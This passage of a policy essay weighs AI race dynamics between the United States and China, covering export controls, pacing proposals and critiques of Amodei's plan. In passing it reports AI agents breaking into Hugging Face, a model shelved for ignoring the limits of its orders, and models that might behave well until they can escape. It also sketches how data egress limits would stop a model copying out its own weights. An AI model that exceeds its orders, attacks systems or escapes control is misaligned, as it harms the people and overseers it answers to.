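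The evidence is weaker for the finding in the title, that falling behind leads people to take risks. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. This effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.11). The estimates also suggest that being ahead did not reduce risk-taking at all among players who had last chosen Unsafe while their opponents chose Safe.

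The rules also gave players who were behind little reason to avoid risk, because a loser could not suffer a setback. A catastrophe from loss of control would harm the loser of the race too, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a government would weigh a danger to everyone. It gives some support to the idea that carelessness, and perhaps caution, spreads from one rival to another. But players' choices depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, so the researchers warn against treating one player's move as the cause of the next.

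Simulation games come closer to the real situation but are harder to measure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, reports lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, spend limited resources on research, safety, spying and diplomacy, and can keep their moves secret. When a team builds an AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll typically helps decide whether it is safe.

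Several patterns recurred. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it a low priority internally. Often, more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, so no single team won. When the race split into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Last-minute negotiations usually failed, and hurried agreements often broke down when a team cheated. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, spent years building trust and agreed on strict verification.

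Three of the game's designers also ran the sessions, decided whether players' moves succeeded and later summarised what they had seen. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and none of the in-person sessions took place in China, so the Chinese leaders in the game mostly reflect how Western players imagine them. A stated aim of the game was also to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The game can show how an agreement might fail, but not how often real agreements would.

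The organisers, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, say that over the years they became more accepting of China "winning" a race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western countries. They also came to see that guarantee as critical to a good outcome. Losing is less frightening if the loser can still govern itself, and in the models this would reduce the pressure to cut safety.

### Comparing a Chinese victory with loss of control

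The strongest case for accepting some accident risk is that a Chinese victory could be permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, and feared that it could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely. In the past, people under dictators could hope that the regime would weaken or that its army would refuse to fire. A government that replaced its soldiers and censors with obedient machines might never face either problem. If so, a Chinese victory, like extinction, could not be undone.

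People have disagreed about such comparisons before. The physicist Arthur Compton, quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind by vaporising the earth's atmosphere in the first atomic test. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Compton thought catastrophe many times worse than the enemy's victory. The slogan implies that catastrophe is less bad, which in the terms used above is a ratio below one.

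Without trying to settle that disagreement, Katzke and Futerman argue that the fear of permanent defeat is also a reason for caution. AI could give one country a decisive military advantage only if its abilities rose suddenly and it could overcome rivals' nuclear weapons. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep pace or interfere in time. But an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. Developers would also find AI hardest to control if its abilities rose suddenly, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail and there would be little time to invent new ones.

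This weakens the claim that each month of lead matters because victory would be final. Anyone who makes that claim has to accept that the machine would also be exceptionally dangerous to its owner. The argument does not show that loss of control is likely, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. It is also weaker against people like Sacks, who would count it as victory if the world ran on American technology. China could win that contest without conquering anyone, but the United States could later reverse that defeat, so the case for risking a catastrophe to avoid it would be much weaker.

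Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a country would still race. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance it would lose control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If loss of control and Chinese dominance are equally bad, the United States should build superintelligence, since 10% is less than 20%.

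The example changes if catastrophe is worse than Chinese dominance. Suppose that it is *k* times as bad and that a Chinese project would also carry a 10% risk of losing control. If the United States goes ahead, its expected loss is 0.1*k*. If it holds back, its expected loss is 0.2 × (0.1*k* + 0.9), or 0.02*k* + 0.18. Holding back is better once *k* is above 2.25. Repeating the calculation with other chances of China going ahead gives:

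| Chance that China goes ahead if the United States holds back | Holding back is better if catastrophe is at least |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance |
| 50% | 9 times as bad |
| 80% | 36 times as bad |
| 100% | Never better |

The calculation is simple. It leaves out war and assumes that an American success would stop China from building its own system. But it shows that the main disagreement is over what China would do if the United States held back. If China is certain to build the system anyway and is just as likely as the United States to have an accident, American restraint removes none of the danger, and even someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than Chinese rule should race. If China would probably hold back too, or could not build the system without American models to copy, racing creates most of the danger it is supposed to prevent.

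In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to try. China could be racing in secret, though Katzke and Futerman think a project of that size would be very hard to conceal because it would need enormous data centres.

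Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States could lose it, it could start a war, or both countries could lose control of AI. The belief in a final victory also creates the danger of war, because a country that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has a reason to attack first, perhaps by sabotaging data centres. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this danger, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. However, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a visible leap in a rival's AI might alarm it just as much.

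An American victory might also be worth less than its supporters assume. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup far more likely, and that a project run quickly and in secret would leave voters and courts little chance to prevent one. The risk of a coup narrows but does not close the gap between an American victory and a Chinese one, and so reduces the accident risk that it would be reasonable to accept.

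Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification would be enough. But the 10 is illustrative, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 points, the threshold would be 50%.

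In Roussel's model, the numbers matter more than the label. Below the ratio of 3.9 in the earlier example, China would rather race while the United States paused, and trust would not help. Above that ratio, the two countries face a trust dilemma or can simply both pause. So whether cooperation is possible depends partly on how dangerous each government believes AI is. Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments are rational and well informed, a strong assumption given that Trump has called the warnings a hoax.

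Aschenbrenner argued that, to win safely, the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Leaders who deny the danger have no reason to slow down for it, however far ahead they are.

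## How recognising the risk could strengthen the American position

Most of the handicap argument assumes that safety shortens the American lead. The mildest reply is that the United States can take the danger seriously, accept some delay and still compete. Sacks could grant that and still object to losing any of the lead. A bolder reply is that recognising the danger helps the United States, because it leads Americans to do things that lengthen the lead or make it more useful.

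Proving that recognising the risk would strengthen the American position is much harder than proving that the United States could still compete. With a lead of *L* months, an American delay of *d* and a Chinese delay of *c*, the United States can still compete as long as *L* − *d* + *c* stays comfortably above zero. To strengthen the American position, recognition must also bring some gain, *g*, and *g* + *c* must be greater than *d*. The gain must come from recognising the danger, so tighter chip controls don't count if Congress would have passed them anyway out of distrust of China.

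### Amodei's plan

Amodei's two essays of 2026 mostly make the milder claim. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
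2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Talks with China.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that anyone complies.

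Amodei argues that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He fears that if Chinese projects took the lead, they would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he thinks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

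In November Amodei turned the domestic part of the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and pacing in general. He wanted the United States to negotiate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Zvi, he also endorsed three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also doesn't consider self-regulation a complete solution.

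### Guarding models against theft

A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A rival that stole a laboratory's weights could obtain even its unreleased models, whereas distillation only lets a rival imitate what customers can see.

People who fear that a model might copy itself out of a data centre have to guard its weights, the same files that a foreign spy would want. Some defences work equally well against both threats. For example, a laboratory can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were ten gigabytes a day, copying them out would take at least 100 days. Ordinary text answers take up so little space that customers might not notice the limit.

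Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025 that California's SB 53 was the strictest AI cybersecurity law then on the books. The law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". He added that no other political group had shown as much interest in stopping China from stealing American models.

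The best objection is that laboratories already have a commercial reason to protect their most valuable property. SB 53 also requires them only to describe their security, not to meet a standard. Awareness of the danger did not make OpenAI secure either. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, and three years later his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its controls only after that.

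Some safety measures could make theft easier. An outside evaluator with an employee's access is one more person a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack. According to Zvi, laboratories have so far given evaluators less access than employees have.

### Export controls and chip tracking

People who expect AI to become extremely powerful have an obvious reason to keep AI chips from a rival. Alexander writes that people worried about safety want to beat China, because anyone who takes superintelligence seriously is reluctant to let a dictator have it. He cites a *Washington Examiner* article that credited "effective altruists" in Washington with some of the strongest bills to preserve the American lead. In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, Zvi, who is more worried about AI than Amodei is, opposed selling China a cut-down version of Nvidia's best chip.

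Critics of the controls see the same connection. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls largely to compute governance, the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling its chips, and to the belief that whoever reaches AGI wins. In the Trump administration, doubts about AGI have coincided with looser controls. One of its advisers dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction, and in December 2025 the administration dropped the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China.

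Chip tracking would serve both safety and competition. A treaty to slow AI would need a way to tell whether a country was secretly gathering chips, and the same technology could expose chip smuggling. In one proposed method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

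Chip smuggling can greatly reduce the American lead in AI computing power. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, with exports banned, the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled, but only 11 to 12 times as much if China smuggled 4% of American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips had reached China illegally, through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules.

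The three bills that Amodei supports address different weaknesses in the controls. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block a licence to sell advanced chips to a foreign adversary, and would ban sales of any chip more powerful than the H200, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026).

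The MATCH Act would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their firms from servicing chipmaking equipment in China's advanced factories, which American toolmakers are already barred from doing (ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). It would also restrict sales of immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 of these machines a year in 2024 and 2025, and that at this rate it could approach or reach parity in making AI chips within a decade. Cutting off the machines could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s, which would matter most to anyone who wants a slowdown of several years.

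But politicians can support all of this without fearing a catastrophe. In November 2026 Johnson, who had ruled out a moratorium two months earlier, saw a growing consensus for tighter chip rules. The immediate cause was a scandal over Huang's affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* credits the scandal with giving the hawks the initiative after two years of losing the argument.

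The argument for export controls also depends on believing that AI is powerful, which is different from believing that it could escape human control. Even people who believe AI is powerful may not support tighter rules. Bessent said in September that nothing else would matter if China won, but in November he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). Fear of losing control of AI therefore adds supporters to a coalition that would exist anyway. These extra supporters probably matter most when business interests oppose controls, as they did when Washington first cleared the H200 and most Republicans stayed quiet.

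### Chip sales compared with safety rules

Alexander compared how much safety rules and chip sales would each reduce America's compute advantage. He estimated that the rules under discussion in 2025 would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. Selling China the B30A, a halved version of Nvidia's flagship chip at about half the price, would cut a 10- to 30-fold advantage to about twofold.

His figures come from IFP, which gives a wider range. IFP expected the United States to add four times as much computing power as China in 2026 if China bought about the same share of Nvidia's chips as before the 2022 controls. In IFP's most extreme case, China would add slightly more than the United States.

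The next table converts these ratios into time at IFP's rate of 3.25 months for each doubling, before any gain from drafting.

| Change | American compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 10-fold to 9.8-fold | 3 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 10-fold to 9.1-fold | 2 weeks |
| China smuggles 4% of American chips | 31-fold to 11.7-fold | 4.6 months |
| B30A sales at the earlier share replace smuggling | 11.7-fold to 4-fold | 5 months |
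| B30A sales, Alexander's lower starting point | 10-fold to 2-fold | 7.5 months |
| B30A sales, Alexander's higher starting point | 30-fold to 2-fold | 12.7 months |

IFP counted the chips each country would add in one year, so China would gain the full benefit only if sales continued long enough to change its total stock. Even so, chip sales on this scale would reduce the American lead far more than the disclosure and testing rules of 2025.

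The comparison leaves out the waits between models that Amodei wants, which could set the United States back by as much as four to six months a year, about the same as in IFP's moderate scenario for chip sales. Alexander's conclusion that safety rules are trivial compared with chip sales therefore applies to rules on testing and reporting, but much less to such waits.

The sales have also been smaller than the estimates assumed. Trump decided in November 2025 not to export the B30A, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). He allowed the weaker H200 instead, provided exporters had the chips tested in the United States, kept shipments to China below half of American sales and paid a 25% charge.

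The number of chips sold matters more than which model they are. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited an IFP estimate that China would buy more than two million H200-class chips within a year if Washington imposed no limits, cutting the American advantage in installed compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million such chips to companies with Chinese ties, and officials had approved 879,868 by 11 May 2026. But Semafor reported that month that Nvidia had sold no H200s in China. Nvidia later described its shipments as limited and said in November that they had stopped, so the large loss Alexander warned about had not happened.

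### The charge of inconsistency

Alexander says some opponents of safety rules are inconsistent. Sacks objected to rules that would shorten the American lead by days while working, by Alexander's account, to dismantle controls that add many months to it. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of AEI, which published an argument against an AI pause in 2023, make a similar charge. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), they write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

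Supporters of chip sales reply that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". Huang argues that bans give Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its chips before exporting them. He told Fox Business in May 2026 that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). Revenue from legal sales also pays for American research.

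Sacks has defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Under that definition, selling chips to China is consistent with opposing safety rules, and the disagreement is about whether the sales make China dependent on American technology.

Beijing has not behaved as the theory predicts. After Lutnick's remark, Chinese regulators advised companies to stop ordering the H20, the chip Nvidia was then selling them, according to TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chips quicker than expected*. Esposito and Sergi report that Beijing later indicated it would approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances. Alexander expects China to use American chips while developing its own, since a government that wants self-sufficiency can keep funding the more expensive option.

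IFP adds that Huawei lacks the factories to take over Nvidia's market. It estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 1–4% of American production and expected China to create demand for Huawei's chips regardless of what Washington allowed. More recent news is better for Huang's case. Mediafax's *Cum folosesc firmele chineze cipurile Nvidia fără să le cumpere* reports Huawei's announcement that its next generation of chips will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. But Huang also says that China has "all the chips they need", which is hard to reconcile with applications to sell it more than three million.

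Another argument for chip sales is that a shortage forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Alexander asks people who believe this whether they would welcome much stricter American safety rules, since those rules would also leave American laboratories with fewer chips, and says they then drop the argument.

The charge is fair against anyone who says that every month of the lead matters and also supports large chip sales. But it is about their priorities, and a safety rule that delays American laboratories by two months still shortens the lead by two months.

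### Using the lead for safety work

A country that is well ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety and still stay in front. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader likewise takes more care as its lead grows.

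If tighter chip controls and an end to distillation produced the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, American laboratories could slow down by 5.5 to 17.5 months and still keep today's lead of about 6.5 months. Amodei hopes a slowdown will gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but this depends on his plan for chips. With today's lead, slowing down by a full year would leave American laboratories more than five months behind China unless it slowed down too.

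Amodei believes that extra time would be useful now because current models are a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Nobody has measured how much safer a month of research makes a model, so even if he is right that the time would be useful, he could be wrong about how much is needed.

A lead over China also does little to relieve the pressure American companies put on one another. If OpenAI is three months behind Anthropic, Anthropic has a reason to hurry even if the best Chinese lab is two years behind. The national lead provides time for safety only if a law or an agreement keeps American companies from using that time to race each other, which is the purpose of Amodei's second step.

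### Selling and deploying reliable systems

Safety work could also help the United States by making its models more trustworthy. Anthropic's paper cites a test in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A bank or hospital that lets customers talk to a model has good reason to care about this difference.

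The armed forces have a similar interest, because a commander cannot safely deploy an agent that ignores the limits of its orders, however intelligent it is. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over this kind of fault after months of work on the model.

Anthropic's success shows that a company can warn about AI and still compete. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic had just posted two consecutive profitable quarters and was beating OpenAI commercially. However, customers may have chosen Anthropic for its models rather than its caution.

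Amodei says that many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think will get them hired. An engineer moving from one American laboratory to another also does not change the US lead over China.

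The main objection is that customers would demand reliability even if nobody had heard of loss of control. Complaints make a company fix a model that deletes files or invents invoices. Fear of catastrophe adds an incentive only to prevent failures too rare to affect sales, such as a model behaving well until it has a chance to escape, and preventing those earns a company little money.

### Accidents and the reaction to them

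Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent severe ones later. He writes that governments overreact after disasters, and that even a small AI disaster could affect the industry the way the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation.

Washington's brief ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was an abrupt reaction to a much smaller scare. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the country's most powerful model, on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department had sent a private letter restricting foreigners' access to the model, apparently because of a jailbreak and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The administration that took the model off the market had spent two years mocking Biden's approach to AI.

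A rough calculation shows how much restraint this argument can justify. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of an accident that leads Congress to stop frontier training for six months, and that safety rules halve that chance. The rules would save about nine days a year on average. That is more than the three days lost to a 2% rise in training costs, but far less than a 60-day wait between models. A much higher chance of an accident or a much longer ban would justify more restraint.

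American rules also cannot prevent an accident at a Chinese laboratory, and such an accident might cause the same panic in Congress. Washington does not always overreact, either. After hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, the White House settled for a voluntary agreement.

### Cautious officials in China

Chinese officials and scientists also debate whether their country is in a position to put safety first. Alexander suggests that if Washington takes the danger seriously, those in Beijing who favour caution will find it easier to act. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that American officials raise pacing in the September dialogue, define urgent safety concerns with their Chinese counterparts and share research.

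If American seriousness about the risk did influence Beijing, the benefit could be large, because a more worried China would be less likely to race ahead while the United States paused. Cautious Chinese officials also have plenty to improve, since only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, according to Anthropic.

There is little evidence that American acknowledgment of the risk helps advocates of caution in China. A complaint at the 2025 Shanghai conference about Washington's talk of dominance suggests that racing rhetoric hurts them, but it doesn't show that warnings help them. Chinese commentators mostly interpreted the warnings of 2026 as an attempt to contain China. No public record shows that an American warning made a Chinese decision more cautious.

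### Objections to Amodei's plan

Amodei wants to widen the American lead with chip controls and use it to slow AI development, but slowing down would shrink the lead. Ending smuggling might add 4.6 months once, while the waits he proposes between models could use up about that much every year. Stopping distillation would also widen the lead, but Chinese laboratories would then rely less on American models, so American delays would slow them less. Amodei can keep the plan consistent by slowing only as much as the lead allows, but the pace would then depend on China's progress rather than on how long safety work takes.

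He admits to a similar tension within Anthropic. A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Others object that the plan looks like containment and so drives away the partner it needs. Anthropic argues that talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, replies that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that, if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. He also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes AI will obey whichever government owns it.

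So far, chip controls have not ended the talks. Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after Washington issued its November rules on rented compute. But Beijing gives up very little by talking. The real test of the objection will come if Washington asks China to slow its laboratories or admit inspectors while still denying it chips.

Karpf asks why the head of an AI company should set the pace. He believes that Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and he points out that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic. He is particularly critical of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Karpf expects voluntary evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before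 Enron collapsed, and he writes that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

In his November essay, Amodei addresses part of this criticism by asking Congress to require evaluators and to preserve the right of people harmed by AI to sue even companies that follow the rules. Who would pay the evaluators and who could dismiss them matters more than whether Amodei had the idea first.

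Some people who are more worried than Amodei think he is still racing. Zvi argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead a race for better safety, and that its rivals respond by joining both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the racing, especially as Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place. Amodei answers that if careful developers left the field, the others would build the technology anyway.

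Zvi also thinks that Amodei gives China too much weight. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution, and that Washington has other ways to restrain Chinese laboratories. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If Amodei would support one, China is the main obstacle to stopping. Otherwise, he opposes a pause for reasons unrelated to China, and Zvi wants to know why Amodei is confident that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, and how the company would find out in time if it could not.
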